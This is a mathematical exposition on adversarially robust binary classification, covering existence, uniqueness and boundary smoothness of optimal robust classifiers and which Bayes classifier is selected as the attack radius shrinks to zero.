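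## Does a best robust classifier exist, is it unique, and how smooth is its boundary?

A best robust classifier exists if some decision set attains the lowest possible adversarial risk. This can fail because a quantity can approach a lower limit without reaching it, as $1/x$ approaches 0 when $x$ grows. For a finite sample, a best classifier always exists, because each input is either vulnerable or safe and the adversarial risk can therefore take only finitely many values. For continuous data, existence needs a proof.

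### Why existence is not obvious

The usual existence proof takes a sequence of sets whose risks approach the lowest value, extracts a subsequence that converges, and shows that the limit has a risk no higher than the limit of the risks. With adversarial risk, both later steps can fail. A sequence of sets may have no limiting set, as in the shrinking checkerboard example. The usual notion of convergence also ignores differences of zero volume, which can change the adversarial risk a great deal.

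In the earlier example of two bell curves with means −1 and +1, the half-line to the right of zero has adversarial risk 0.309 at an attack radius of 0.5. Adding every rational number to the half-line leaves the standard risk at 0.159, because the rational numbers have total length zero. But every point of the line has a rational number within reach, so every class-0 input becomes vulnerable and the adversarial risk rises to 0.654. Therefore, if we know a limit only up to a set of zero volume, its adversarial risk is not determined.

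### Open balls and a reference measure

Bungert and colleagues solve the second problem with the second version of their perimeter, which ignores negligible changes to a set. Two sets count as equal if their difference has zero mass under a reference measure $\nu$. The half-line with the rational numbers added then gets the value 0.309 again. Their proof uses a version of the problem in which a class-0 input is vulnerable only if the part of $A$ within its reach has positive $\nu$-mass, and the same rule applies to class 1 and the complement of $A$.

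Using the data distribution as $\nu$ can give the wrong answer, although it looks like the natural choice. Suppose that half of the data sit at −1 with label 0, the other half sit at +1 with label 1, and the attack radius lies between 1 and 2. The balls around the two points then overlap. An attacker can move either input to a point in the overlap, and whichever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs, so no classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/2. If $\nu$ is the data distribution, however, only −1 and +1 have mass, and each lies outside the ball around the other. The overlap then has no effect on the computed risk, which is zero for every threshold between −1 and +1.

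The reference measure must therefore cover every place the adversary can reach, including places without data. In ordinary $d$-dimensional space, adding a Gaussian distribution to the data distribution is enough, both for finite samples and for data with densities. The proof also works in more general metric spaces, provided that doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies its mass by a bounded factor.

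### Minimizing over scores, then cutting at a level

The checkerboard problem remains. Bungert and colleagues deal with it by admitting scores $u$ with values between 0 and 1 alongside sets. The risk of a score under attack is

$$J_{\varepsilon}(u) = \int \sup_{B_{\varepsilon}(x)} u\; d\rho_0(x) + \int \Big(1 - \inf_{B_{\varepsilon}(x)} u\Big)\, d\rho_1(x),$$

which is the ordinary error of the score plus $\varepsilon$ times its nonlocal total variation. If $u$ takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the adversarial risk of the set where $u = 1$. The problem is now convex, and it has a solution. Any sequence of such scores has a subsequence whose averages over every region converge. The checkerboards, for example, converge to the constant score 1/2. The limit's risk is no higher than the limit of the risks, so a sequence that approaches the lowest value leads to a score that attains it.

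The coarea formula then leads back from scores to sets:

$$J_{\varepsilon}(u) = \int_0^1 R_{\varepsilon}(\{u \ge t\})\, dt.$$

The risk of a score is thus the average of the adversarial risks of its level sets. Let $m$ be the lowest adversarial risk of any set. Every level set has risk at least $m$, so every score does too. If a score attains $m$, then almost all of its level sets must attain $m$ as well. We can therefore minimize over scores, cut the result at almost any height, and obtain a minimizing set. This is why Bungert and colleagues call the relaxation exact. In the two-point example, the constant score 1/2 has risk 1/2. Cutting it at a height up to 1/2 gives the whole line, and cutting it higher gives the empty set. Both sets have adversarial risk 1/2, the lowest possible.

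The level set still needs one repair, because it is a minimizer only up to a $\nu$-negligible change. Bungert and colleagues add the whole ball around an input to the set if all but a negligible part of the ball is already inside, and remove the whole ball if all but a negligible part is outside. These two rules never conflict, because overlapping open balls share a region of positive $\nu$-mass, which cannot lie both almost entirely inside the set and almost entirely outside it.

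### Closed balls and a larger family of sets

This repair fails for closed balls, which can touch at a single point. That point may have zero $\nu$-mass even though the two balls require different labels there. With finite data, such a point can greatly change the lowest possible risk. For the two inputs at −1 and +1 and a radius of 1, the open balls are disjoint, and the half-line to the right of zero has adversarial risk 0. The closed balls share the point 0. Whichever label 0 gets, the adversary can move the input with the other label there, so the lowest possible risk is 1/2.

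Awasthi and colleagues prove existence for closed balls differently. They first enlarge the family of permitted sets to include all universally measurable sets. A set is universally measurable if every finite Borel measure assigns it a definite mass once subsets of zero-mass sets also count as having zero mass. Dilating such a set with closed balls gives another universally measurable set, so the risk is always well defined.

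The proof establishes convergence for the dilations of the sets, because dilations have much more regular boundaries than the sets themselves. Every boundary point of a dilation touches a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside it. This property also holds in the limit, and a boundary that has it must have zero volume. Any sequence $A_n$ therefore has a subsequence for which every point, apart from a set of zero volume, eventually stays inside the dilations or stays outside them. If the risks of the $A_n$ approach the lowest possible value, the points that belong to infinitely many sets of the subsequence form a minimizer.

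The argument works only if at least one class has a density, because otherwise a set of zero volume could hold data of both classes. The 2021 conference version lacked this condition, and the extended version adds it. For finite samples, where the condition fails, the counting argument at the start of this section proves existence with open or closed balls. Morris and colleagues also credit Pydi and Jog with an existence proof for closed balls that uses optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

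Using open balls keeps all the sets Borel and leads to the convex problem. The closed-ball proof works for every norm and gives information about every sequence of classifiers whose risk approaches the lowest possible value. It uses only a few properties of dilation, so Awasthi and colleagues could also apply it to a simple model of attacks that replace characters in a text. They left open whether a minimizer exists for attacks that rotate the input or rescale each of its coordinates.

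### A smallest and a largest minimizer

If a minimizer exists, there are often many. In the two-point example with radius 1.5, the ball around −1 is the interval from −2.5 to 0.5, and the ball around +1 is the interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Any set that avoids the first interval protects the class-0 input, and any set that contains the second protects the class-1 input. All these sets have the lowest possible adversarial risk, 1/2. The Bayes classifier that assigns label 1 to every point right of zero is not a minimizer, because it leaves both inputs exposed and so has adversarial risk 1.

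Submodularity brings some order into this collection. If $A$ and $B$ are both minimizers with risk $m$, then

$$R_{\varepsilon}(A \cup B) + R_{\varepsilon}(A \cap B) \le R_{\varepsilon}(A) + R_{\varepsilon}(B) = 2m.$$

Neither term on the left can be below $m$, so both equal $m$, and the union and the intersection are also minimizers. Bungert and colleagues use this to construct a largest minimizer by taking the union of a sequence of minimizers whose $\nu$-masses approach the greatest possible value. Intersections give a smallest minimizer in the same way. Up to $\nu$-negligible changes, each is unique and every other minimizer lies between them. In the two-point example, the smallest minimizer is the empty set and the largest is the whole line.

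In another of their examples, four data points lie at the corners of a square with side $2\varepsilon$, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. The open discs of radius $\varepsilon$ around the points touch but do not overlap, so a set has zero adversarial risk if it contains the two class-1 discs and avoids the two class-0 discs. The smallest minimizer is the union of the two class-1 discs, and the largest is everything outside the two class-0 discs. Every set between these two is also a minimizer, however ragged its boundary.

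### When differences between minimizers do not matter

In the four-point problem, we can move from one minimizer to another through sets that are all minimizers. In the two-point problem, however, the Bayes classifier lies between the smallest and largest minimizers but has twice their risk. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) bases its definition of uniqueness on this difference. Two minimizers $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains $A_1 \cap A_2$ and lies in $A_1 \cup A_2$ is also a minimizer. The minimizer is unique up to degeneracy if all minimizers are equivalent, which is true in the four-point problem but not in the two-point problem.

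Frank proves that, for data with densities, uniqueness holds exactly when all minimizers expose the same mass of class-0 inputs, $\rho_0(A^{\varepsilon})$. Every minimizer has total risk $m$, so they then also expose the same mass of class-1 inputs. Uniqueness therefore fails when two minimizers split the same total error differently between the classes.

Her other condition resembles the one for the Bayes classifier, which is unique if no data lies where both classes are equally dense. In the adversarial problem, an optimal attack moves the inputs of each class by at most $\varepsilon$ to make the error of the best classifier for the moved data as large as possible. The adversarial minimizer is unique if, for some optimal attack, no moved data lies where the moved classes are equally dense.

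Frank works out several examples on a line:

| Data | Best decision sets | Unique up to degeneracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally common bell curves, means −1 and +1, standard deviation 1 | Right of zero for radii up to 1; everything or nothing from radius 1 on | Only for radii below 1 |
| Two equally common bell curves with the same mean, class 1 narrower | An interval around the mean | For every radius |
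| $\rho_0 = (1+x)/6$ and $\rho_1 = (1-x)/3$ on the interval from −1 to 1 | A half-line extending to the left for radii up to about 0.225; everything from there on | Except at that one radius |
| Inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1; label 1 has probability 1/4 left of zero and 3/4 right of it | Right of any threshold between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for radii up to 1/3; everything or nothing from 1/3 on | For no radius |

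In the last example, the Bayes classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not. At radius 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has an adversarial risk of 40%. Moving the threshold slightly to the right exposes more class-1 inputs to the right of zero and protects class-0 inputs to the left of zero, and these effects cancel because both groups have density 3/8. A score that rises steadily from 0 at −0.2 to 1 at 0.2 solves the relaxed problem, and cutting it at different heights gives the different thresholds. Their standard risks differ, however. The threshold at zero misclassifies 25% of unattacked inputs and the thresholds at the two ends misclassify 30%, so choosing well among equally robust classifiers can improve accuracy.

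Frank observes that uniqueness often fails at only a few radii when one class is more common than the other, but why this happens is an open problem. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) connects her notion of uniqueness to whether training with a convex loss leads to a robust classifier.

### Pieces that protect nothing

A class-1 input is protected only if the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it has label 1, so a piece of $A$ too small to contain such a ball protects no class-1 input. The adversary can still move nearby class-0 inputs onto the piece, where they are misclassified. Deleting the piece can therefore lower the risk but never raise it.

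Let $B$ be the opening of $A$, which makes this deletion everywhere at once. The two sets have the same erosion, so the same class-1 inputs are safe from attack. Since $B$ lies inside $A$, its dilation lies inside the dilation of $A$, so no additional class-0 inputs become vulnerable. Hence $R_{\varepsilon}(B) \le R_{\varepsilon}(A)$. The same argument works for closing, with the classes exchanged. So if $A$ is a minimizer, its opening and closing are too.

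Bungert and colleagues extend this result by showing that every Borel set $B$ between the opening and the closing of a minimizer $A$ is also a minimizer. The closing has the same dilation as $A$ and contains $B$, so $B$ exposes no more class-0 inputs than $A$ does. $B$ also protects at least as many class-1 inputs, because it contains the opening, which has the same erosion as $A$.

These operations never raise the adversarial risk, but they can raise the standard risk. In another of Frank's examples, class 0 makes up 10% of the data and is spread evenly over the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, while class 1 fills the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At radius 0.15, labelling everything 1 is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 10%. Labelling the stretch from −0.1 to 0.1 as 0 instead leaves a gap in the set labelled 1. The gap is too short to contain a ball of radius 0.15, so an attack can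 still get every class-0 input labelled 1. It is also too far from the class-1 inputs for an attack to move any of them into it. The adversarial risk therefore stays at 10%, but the standard risk falls from 10% to 6%. Closing the set would fill the gap and raise the standard risk back to 10%.

For data with densities on a line, Frank proves that every minimizer is equivalent to a union of intervals longer than $2\varepsilon$, separated by gaps longer than $2\varepsilon$. In higher dimensions, Awasthi and colleagues find one minimizer that is a union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ and another whose complement is such a union. A single minimizer with both properties need not exist.

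### How smooth a minimizer can be

Opening a set gives every boundary point a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ that touches it from inside. This rules out outward corners, but inward corners can remain, for example where the boundaries of two overlapping discs meet. Closing a set gives touching balls on the outside and rules out inward corners. Under Euclidean attacks, a boundary with touching balls of radius $\varepsilon$ on both sides is of class $C^{1,1}$. That is, it has a tangent plane at every point, and the plane's direction changes by at most a constant times the distance moved along the boundary.

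Opening and closing in turn does not always produce such a boundary, as we saw with the two touching discs. In the four-point example, no minimizer has touching balls of radius $\varepsilon$ on both sides along its whole boundary. The smallest minimizer, for instance, is two separate discs. Near the centre of the square, the gap between them fits only a disc of radius $(\sqrt{2}-1)\varepsilon$, about $0.41\varepsilon$, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ that touches one disc there from outside overlaps the other.

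Bungert and colleagues instead use the freedom to choose a set $B$ between the opening and the closing of a minimizer. A point belongs to $B$ if its distance to the opening is at most $\kappa$ times its distance to the outside of the closing. With $\kappa = 1$, the boundary of $B$ would run midway between the two. They replace both distances with smoothed versions so that, for almost every $\kappa$ between 1/2 and 2, the boundary of $B$ is infinitely differentiable wherever the boundaries of the opening and the closing differ. Where they coincide, a ball touches the boundary from each side, so the boundary is $C^{1,1}$.

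The difficult places are where the gap between the two boundaries narrows to nothing. For a fixed attack radius, Bungert and colleagues give two bounds on how much the new boundary's direction changes between two points a distance $h$ apart, where the gap has width about $g$. One is of order $h/g$ and is useful where the gap is wide, and the other is of order $h + \sqrt{g}$ and is useful where it is narrow. Using the first bound when $g \geq h^{2/3}$ and the second when $g$ is smaller shows that the change is at most of order $h^{1/3}$ for small $h$.

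The resulting minimizer has a $C^{1,1/3}$ boundary, so its tangent plane turns by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance moved. The theorem requires Euclidean attacks, but it holds for every positive radius and every data distribution, including that of a finite sample, which is not smooth. For other norms, smoothness has to be judged relative to the attack ball, since $\ell_{\infty}$ attacks leave the corners of an axis-parallel square intact.

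Bungert and colleagues do not claim that the exponent 1/3 is the best possible, but they expect nothing better than $C^{1,1}$ in general. To see why, let class 1 fill all points in the plane within a small distance $\delta$ of a line segment. The $\varepsilon$-balls around these points fill a racetrack shape with two straight sides and two semicircular ends of radius $\delta + \varepsilon$. Let class 0 fill the surrounding region, starting at distance $\varepsilon$ from the racetrack. A classifier with zero adversarial risk must then label the racetrack 1 and the area immediately around it 0, so the optimal boundary is the racetrack's edge. The curvature of this edge jumps from 0 to $1/(\delta+\varepsilon)$ where the straight sides meet the semicircles, so the boundary is $C^{1,1}$ but not twice continuously differentiable.

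### Is every minimizer smooth?

The theorem guarantees one smooth minimizer, but others can be as ragged as those in the four-point example. That raggedness depends on places where one class is absent. If both classes have positive density everywhere, any speck that enlarges the dilation of $A$ exposes some class-0 inputs, so a minimizer cannot contain one unless it also protects some class-1 inputs. Every minimizer might therefore have a smooth boundary for such data.

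In the winter 2025 talk *Regularity guarantees for adversarially robust learning*, Morris announced that the decision boundary of a minimizer is $C^2$, or twice continuously differentiable, when the data have a continuous and bounded density. Morris's argument is that a set with a corner or cusp is not optimal, which follows from changing the set slightly near that point and calculating the effect on the risk to second order. At the remaining points, the boundary is $C^1$, meaning that its tangent varies continuously, and the equation that an optimal boundary must satisfy then implies that it is $C^2$. In *Adversarial training*, a talk in Berlin in September, Murray (2026) described recent work that "establishes smoothness of classification boundaries under mild assumptions".

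The $C^2$ result must require a further condition. In the racetrack example, both densities can fall continuously to zero at the edges of their regions. They are then continuous and bounded, but the optimal boundary is still the same racetrack, which is not $C^2$. Requiring a density to stay positive near the decision boundary would exclude this case.

Morris and Murray were more cautious in their October 2026 paper with Stinson, where they write that the regularity of minimizers is "not well-understood in general" and that it is unknown whether any regularity can be assumed in advance. This is compatible with the announced theorem if the theorem covers well-behaved densities, since the paper also treats finite samples and attacks in any norm. Until the theorem's exact conditions are settled, the $C^{1,1/3}$ result is safer to build on, although it concerns only one well-chosen minimizer.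 The proofs in the October paper work for an arbitrary minimizer and do not assume that its boundary is smooth.

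## Which classifier is selected as the attack radius shrinks to zero?

The adversarial risk $R(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A)$ is the standard risk plus a perimeter term with weight $\varepsilon$. As the attack radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the perimeter term vanishes, so the classifiers that minimize the adversarial risk approach the Bayes classifiers, which minimize the standard risk. When there are several Bayes classifiers, the perimeter term can still determine which of them the robust classifiers approach.

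### Where Bayes classifiers tie

A Bayes classifier may give either label to points where the two densities are equal. The smallest Bayes classifier, as Morris and Murray define it, contains none of these points, and the largest contains them all. If the densities are smooth and their difference has a non-zero gradient wherever they are equal, these points form a surface with zero volume, so any two Bayes classifiers differ only on a set of zero volume.

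More than one classifier minimizes the standard risk when the two densities agree on a region with positive volume. If a coin toss decides the label of every input in some square, for example, a classifier that cuts the square once has the same standard risk as one that covers it with a fine checkerboard. The checkerboard has a much higher risk under attack, because every input in it is close to a boundary. Ties also arise where there are no data, since both densities are zero there.

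To see the perimeter's influence at small radius, subtract the lowest possible standard risk $R^*$ from the adversarial risk and divide by $\varepsilon$:

$$J_{\varepsilon}(A) = \frac{R(A) - R^*}{\varepsilon} + \mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A).$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ does not change the minimizers. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) points out that without this division, one could prove only that the minimizers approach some Bayes classifier. The division makes the penalty for any fixed excess of standard risk grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while Bayes classifiers are penalized only for their perimeter.

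The formula also applies to near ties at a positive radius. If the densities differ by a small amount $\eta$ in some region, relabelling an area $S$ of it increases the standard risk by $\eta S$. The change is worthwhile if it reduces the perimeter by more than $\eta S/\varepsilon$.

### Gamma-convergence

Computing the limit of $J_{\varepsilon}(A)$ for each fixed set $A$ would not settle the question, because the minimizer changes with $\varepsilon$. We need a notion of limit that also controls sets that move. Gamma-convergence is the standard one. Here, sets $A_{\varepsilon}$ converge to $A$ if the volume of the region where they differ from $A$ tends to zero. Functionals $F_{\varepsilon}$ Gamma-converge to $F$ if they meet two conditions:

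- **Lower bound.** Whenever $A_{\varepsilon}$ converges to $A$, the values $F_{\varepsilon}(A_{\varepsilon})$ cannot stay below $F(A)$ in the limit: $F(A) \le \liminf F_{\varepsilon}(A_{\varepsilon})$.
- **Recovery sequence.** For every $A$, some sequence $A_{\varepsilon}$ converges to $A$ and does no worse than $F(A)$ in the limit: $\limsup F_{\varepsilon}(A_{\varepsilon}) \le F(A)$.

Compactness is a separate requirement: any sequence of sets with bounded values $F_{\varepsilon}(A_{\varepsilon})$ must have a convergent subsequence. Now let $A_{\varepsilon}$ be minimizers and let a subsequence converge to $A$. Take any competitor $B$ with its recovery sequence $B_{\varepsilon}$. Since $A_{\varepsilon}$ does at least as well as $B_{\varepsilon}$ at every radius,

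$$F(A) \le \liminf F_{\varepsilon}(A_{\varepsilon}) \le \limsup F_{\varepsilon}(B_{\varepsilon}) \le F(B).$$

So $A$ minimizes $F$. Without compactness, the minimizers might have no limit for this argument to describe.

### The limit of the nonlocal perimeter

Bungert and Stinson prove that the nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges to a weighted surface area. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region whose boundary is not too rough (a Lipschitz domain), that the adversary stays inside that region, and that attacks are Euclidean. The densities $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ must be bounded and have bounded variation, so they may jump across surfaces but cannot oscillate without limit. The total density $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ must stay above a positive constant.

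These assumptions also give compactness as the radius shrinks to zero. Compactness fails at a fixed radius, as the shrinking checkerboards showed, but here a checkerboard with cells finer than $\varepsilon$ has a perimeter of order $1/\varepsilon$, so a bound on the perimeters excludes it. The proof surrounds each set with a ramp, a function that equals 1 on the set and falls to 0 at distance $\varepsilon$. The ramp's slope is $1/\varepsilon$ in the outer strip and zero elsewhere, so its variation weighted by $\rho_0$ is at most the class-0 part of the perimeter. A second ramp, inside the set, gives the same bound for $\rho_1$ and the class-1 part. Because the total density has a positive lower bound, at least one class is reasonably dense at every point. Two regions therefore cover the domain, and on each, one of the ramps has bounded ordinary variation, so the classical compactness theorem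 applies.

The lower bound on the total density excludes regions without data. Suppose an empty gap wider than $2\varepsilon$ separates the classes. Any boundary in the gap that stays at least $\varepsilon$ from the data has zero nonlocal perimeter, however ragged it is. These boundaries remain tied as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so shrinking the attack radius to zero doesn't select the widest-margin boundary, in the middle of the gap. Photographs of clearly different objects probably resemble this case more than the coin-toss case, which limits what the theorem can explain about image classifiers.

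The bounded-variation assumption excludes a stranger example. Let class 0 fill a region with an infinitely long boundary, such as the Koch snowflake, and let class 1 fill the rest. An adversary cannot add errors to a classifier that already labels every input wrongly, so that classifier's nonlocal perimeter is zero at every radius, even though its ordinary perimeter is infinite. Requiring both densities to be positive everywhere would also exclude this example, but Bungert and Stinson reject that requirement as unreasonable for classification because it would mix the two classes everywhere.

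If the densities are continuous, the limit is the surface area of the boundary weighted by $\rho_0 + \rho_1$, which matches the strip calculation for smooth boundaries. For other norms, Lunk and colleagues prove compactness and the lower bound with the extra factor $\|n\|_*$, again for continuous densities.

If the densities jump at the boundary, each has one value just inside $A$ and another just outside. The limit perimeter is then

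$$\mathrm{Per}(A) = \int_{\partial A} \min\big\{\rho_0^{\mathrm{in}} + \rho_1^{\mathrm{in}},\;\; \rho_0^{\mathrm{out}} + \rho_1^{\mathrm{out}},\;\; \rho_0^{\mathrm{out}} + \rho_1^{\mathrm{in}}\big\}\, dS.$$

The third sum is the loss from leaving the boundary where it is, with class-0 inputs exposed outside and class-1 inputs inside. Moving the boundary slightly inward puts both strips on the inner side of the jump and gives the first sum, and moving it slightly outward gives the second. The remaining combination, $\rho_0^{\mathrm{in}} + \rho_1^{\mathrm{out}}$, would require a boundary facing the other way, which no set close to $A$ in volume has.

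The weight can therefore depend on which side of the boundary has label 1, even under Euclidean attacks, but only where both densities jump. Where at least one density is continuous, the weight is the sum of each density's smaller one-sided value, regardless of which side has label 1.

### A jump on a line

Bungert and Stinson illustrate the formula on the interval from −1 to 1 with the decision set $A = (-1, 0)$. Suppose first that class 1 has density 1 on the left half and class 0 has density 1 on the right half, so the classifier is right everywhere. (The total mass is 2 instead of 1, which only rescales the results.) Both strips beside the boundary at 0 are full of correctly classified inputs, so the nonlocal perimeter is 2 at every small radius.

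If the boundary moves right by $\delta \le \varepsilon$, the outer strip still contains class-0 inputs throughout, but the inner strip contains class-1 inputs only over a length $\varepsilon - \delta$. The perimeter falls to $2 - \delta/\varepsilon$, which is 1 when $\delta = \varepsilon$. This shift tends to zero with the radius, so the shifted sets converge to $A$. The three sums in the formula are 1, 1 and 2, so the limit perimeter is 1, although the perimeter of $A$ itself is 2 at every small radius.

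With the labels reversed, class 0 fills the left half and class 1 the right half, so $A$ is wrong everywhere. The adversary therefore gains nothing at the boundary, and the perimeter is 0. A shift in either direction creates correctly labelled inputs near the boundary, and a shift of at least $\varepsilon$ raises the perimeter to 1. The three sums are now 1, 1 and 0, so the limit is 0.

In the correctly labelled case, the shift lowers the perimeter because the classifier now gets the class-0 inputs between 0 and $\delta$ wrong without an attack, so they count towards the standard risk. Bungert and Stinson describe this as a "preemptive stabilizing perturbation". The reduction in perimeter at most cancels the increase in standard risk, so the total doesn't fall. The adversarial risk is $2\varepsilon$ for every shift up to $\varepsilon$, and $\delta + \varepsilon$ for larger ones.

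### The selection theorem and its source condition

The selection theorem states that, under the assumptions above and one more, any sequence of adversarial minimizers with radii tending to zero has a subsequence that converges to a solution of

$$\min\big\{\mathrm{Per}(A) : A \text{ is a Bayes classifier}\big\}.$$

In the coin-toss square, for example, the minimizers cannot approach a checkerboard if a single cut has a smaller weighted length. The theorem is stated for a subsequence because several Bayes classifiers may tie for the least perimeter, and the minimizers may alternate between them as the radius shrinks.

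The additional assumption is a source condition, the term in inverse problems for a regularity requirement on the solution being sought. Here it requires that some Bayes classifier of least weighted perimeter have a recovery sequence that differs from it by a volume much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The volume must be this small because the first term of $J_{\varepsilon}$ divides the excess standard risk by $\varepsilon$, so a recovery sequence that lowers the perimeter by relabelling a volume of order $\varepsilon$ may add a fixed amount to this term. The general proof of Gamma-convergence allows relabelling of that order, so it doesn't guarantee the condition.

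The condition holds if the densities are continuous and the chosen Bayes classifier has a sufficiently smooth boundary. In that case no shift is needed, and the classifier is its own recovery sequence. A stronger version of the condition, which covers every Bayes classifier of finite perimeter, implies that the whole functional $J_{\varepsilon}$ Gamma-converges.

Jumps in the densities can break the condition. In the correctly labelled example, reaching the limit value of 1 takes a shift of about $\varepsilon$, which is too large. This doesn't affect the selection there, because only one Bayes classifier exists, but it does matter in a second example, which Bungert and Stinson use to illustrate the selection. On the interval from −2 to 2, class 0 has density 3/16 to the left of −1, 2/16 between −1 and 1, and 0 to the right of 1. Class 1 has densities 0, 2/16 and 5/16 on the same three intervals.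 If $A$ is everything to the right of a threshold, every threshold from −1 to 1 gives a Bayes classifier, with standard risk 1/4. The limit perimeter is 3/16 for the threshold −1 and 4/16 for all the others. Bungert and Stinson conclude that the threshold −1 solves the limit problem and that the imbalance between the classes favours class 1.

The adversarial minimizers don't follow this preference. At a small positive radius, the risks are as follows.

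| Threshold | Standard risk | Radius times perimeter | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1-\varepsilon$ | $1/4 + 3\varepsilon/16$ | $3\varepsilon/16$ | $1/4 + 6\varepsilon/16$ |
| $-1$ | $1/4$ | $5\varepsilon/16$ | $1/4 + 5\varepsilon/16$ |
| from $-1+\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ | $1/4$ | $4\varepsilon/16$ | $1/4 + 4\varepsilon/16$ |
| $1$ | $1/4$ | $7\varepsilon/16$ | $1/4 + 7\varepsilon/16$ |

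Only a classifier that mislabels a strip of class-0 inputs to the left of −1 can achieve the perimeter of 3/16, and the mislabeling adds as much risk as the perimeter does. The thresholds in the third row all tie for the lowest adversarial risk. A sequence of minimizers can therefore converge to any threshold from −1 to 1, so shrinking the attack radius to zero doesn't single one out. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the source condition fails at −1. But when both densities jump at the boundary, we can't predict the selected classifier from the limit perimeter alone, although this prediction is sound for continuous densities.

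### In what sense the boundary is a minimal surface

The selected set $A$ must contain every point with $\rho_1 > \rho_0$ and exclude every point with $\rho_0 > \rho_1$, so its boundary can move only within the region where the densities are equal. There, the boundary minimizes area weighted by the total density. If the total density is constant in that region, the free parts of the boundary are straight lines in the plane and minimal surfaces in space. A minimal surface is one whose area no small local change can reduce to first order, like a soap film across a wire loop. If the density varies, the boundary may bend to pass through sparser data.

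The edge of the tied region acts as an obstacle. Suppose that class 1 is denser inside the unit circle, class 0 is denser outside the circle of radius 2, and the two densities are equal in the ring between them. If the total density is constant in the ring, the shortest permitted boundary is the unit circle. Pulling this circle inward would shorten it, so it isn't a minimal curve, but doing so would mislabel inputs that are more likely to belong to class 1. If the total density in the ring instead falls as $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre, a circle of radius $r$ has a weighted length proportional to $1/r$. The best boundary is then the outer circle, which is twice as long as the inner one but runs through data a quarter as dense.

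When the Bayes classifier is unique, it is the one selected in the limit. Its boundary is the surface where the two densities cross, whatever that surface's area or curvature.

The constraint arises because $\varepsilon$ sets both the width of the strips and the weight of the perimeter. Bungert and Stinson also study a variant that keeps the weight at a fixed value $\alpha$ while the width shrinks. Its limit is

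$$R(A) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Per}(A),$$

and it needs no source condition. A minimizer of this functional may accept a higher standard risk in return for a smaller boundary, as in image denoising. For $\alpha \neq \varepsilon$, however, the variant isn't adversarial training.

The selection result has an analogue for two-layer neural networks, which Lunk and colleagues prove for a related training objective.

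### Why convergence in volume is weak

The theorem guarantees only that the volume of the region where the minimizers and their limit disagree tends to zero. A set could satisfy this and still contain a small island of wrongly labeled inputs far from the limiting boundary, as long as the island shrinks with the radius. The island may not show up in the perimeter either, because its boundary is also small. But an adversary can move nearby inputs into the island, so that they get the wrong label too.

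Convergence in Hausdorff distance rules out such islands. Morris and Murray prove it for data with a unique Bayes classifier, where there is nothing to select. When there are several Bayes classifiers, the selection theorem gives only convergence in volume, which is weaker.

### Graphs built on data points

In practice, the densities are unknown and only a sample is available, so Bungert and Stinson define a version of the perimeter on a graph. Its nodes are $n$ data points drawn at random from the total density, and edges connect any two points at most $\varepsilon_n$ apart. A classifier is a subset $A$ of the points. Some label-0 points outside $A$ have a neighbour in $A$, and some label-1 points in $A$ have a neighbour outside it. The graph perimeter of $A$ is the share of all points that belong to either group, divided by $\varepsilon_n$. The adversary here can move an input only to the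 position of another data point.

As $n$ grows, the graph perimeter Gamma-converges with probability one to the same limit perimeter, and compactness holds too, provided that $\varepsilon_n$ tends to zero slowly enough. To compare a set of points with a set in space, the proof assigns each data point a cell of the domain containing $1/n$ of the total mass. The cells can be chosen so that no point of a cell is further from its data point than a distance of order

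$$\delta_n = \frac{(\log n)^{3/4}}{n^{1/2}} \;\text{ in the plane, and }\; \delta_n = \Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/d} \;\text{ in } d \ge 3 \text{ dimensions}.$$

The attack radius must be much larger than $\delta_n$. Otherwise many points have no neighbours within that radius, and the graph perimeter misses most of the boundary. In three or more dimensions, the graph also becomes connected at a radius of order $\delta_n$.

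In this idealized model, each point has a share of both labels, in proportion to the class masses in its cell. Bungert and Stinson say that other labelling schemes also work if they approach these proportions as $n$ grows. Their theorem concerns the perimeter on the graph and doesn't extend the selection result to classifiers trained on a sample.

The condition on the radius is mild in low dimensions but becomes severe as the dimension grows. Ignoring constants, reducing $\delta_n$ to 0.1 takes about 2,100 points in the plane and about 260 billion in ten dimensions.

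## What equation does the optimal boundary satisfy, and how does it move as the radius grows?

At a positive attack radius, a set $A$ that minimizes adversarial risk satisfies an exact equation wherever its boundary is smooth enough. The equation comes from the same reasoning as setting a derivative to zero. Pushing a piece of the boundary slightly outward or inward cannot lower the risk, so the risk stays the same to first order.

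### A balance between the two edges of the strip

On a line, let $A$ be an interval with right end $b$. Moving $b$ to the right by a small $\delta$ adds a stretch of length $\delta$ at $b+\varepsilon$ to the dilation of $A$, which exposes the class-0 inputs there. It also adds a stretch of length $\delta$ at $b-\varepsilon$ to the erosion, which protects the class-1 inputs there. The risk therefore changes by about $\delta\,[\rho_0(b+\varepsilon) - \rho_1(b-\varepsilon)]$. Since $\delta$ can have either sign, a minimizer must satisfy

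$$\rho_1(b-\varepsilon) = \rho_0(b+\varepsilon).$$

The adversary can already cause an error on every input well inside the strip, so a small move of the boundary changes the error only at the strip's two edges. The condition for the optimal boundary $b$ therefore does not involve the densities at $b$, which are the ones the Bayes classifier compares.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality. For the two bell curves with means −1 and +1, the threshold at zero satisfies it at every radius, by symmetry. But beyond radius 1, zero is the worst threshold, and the best classifier gives every input the same label.

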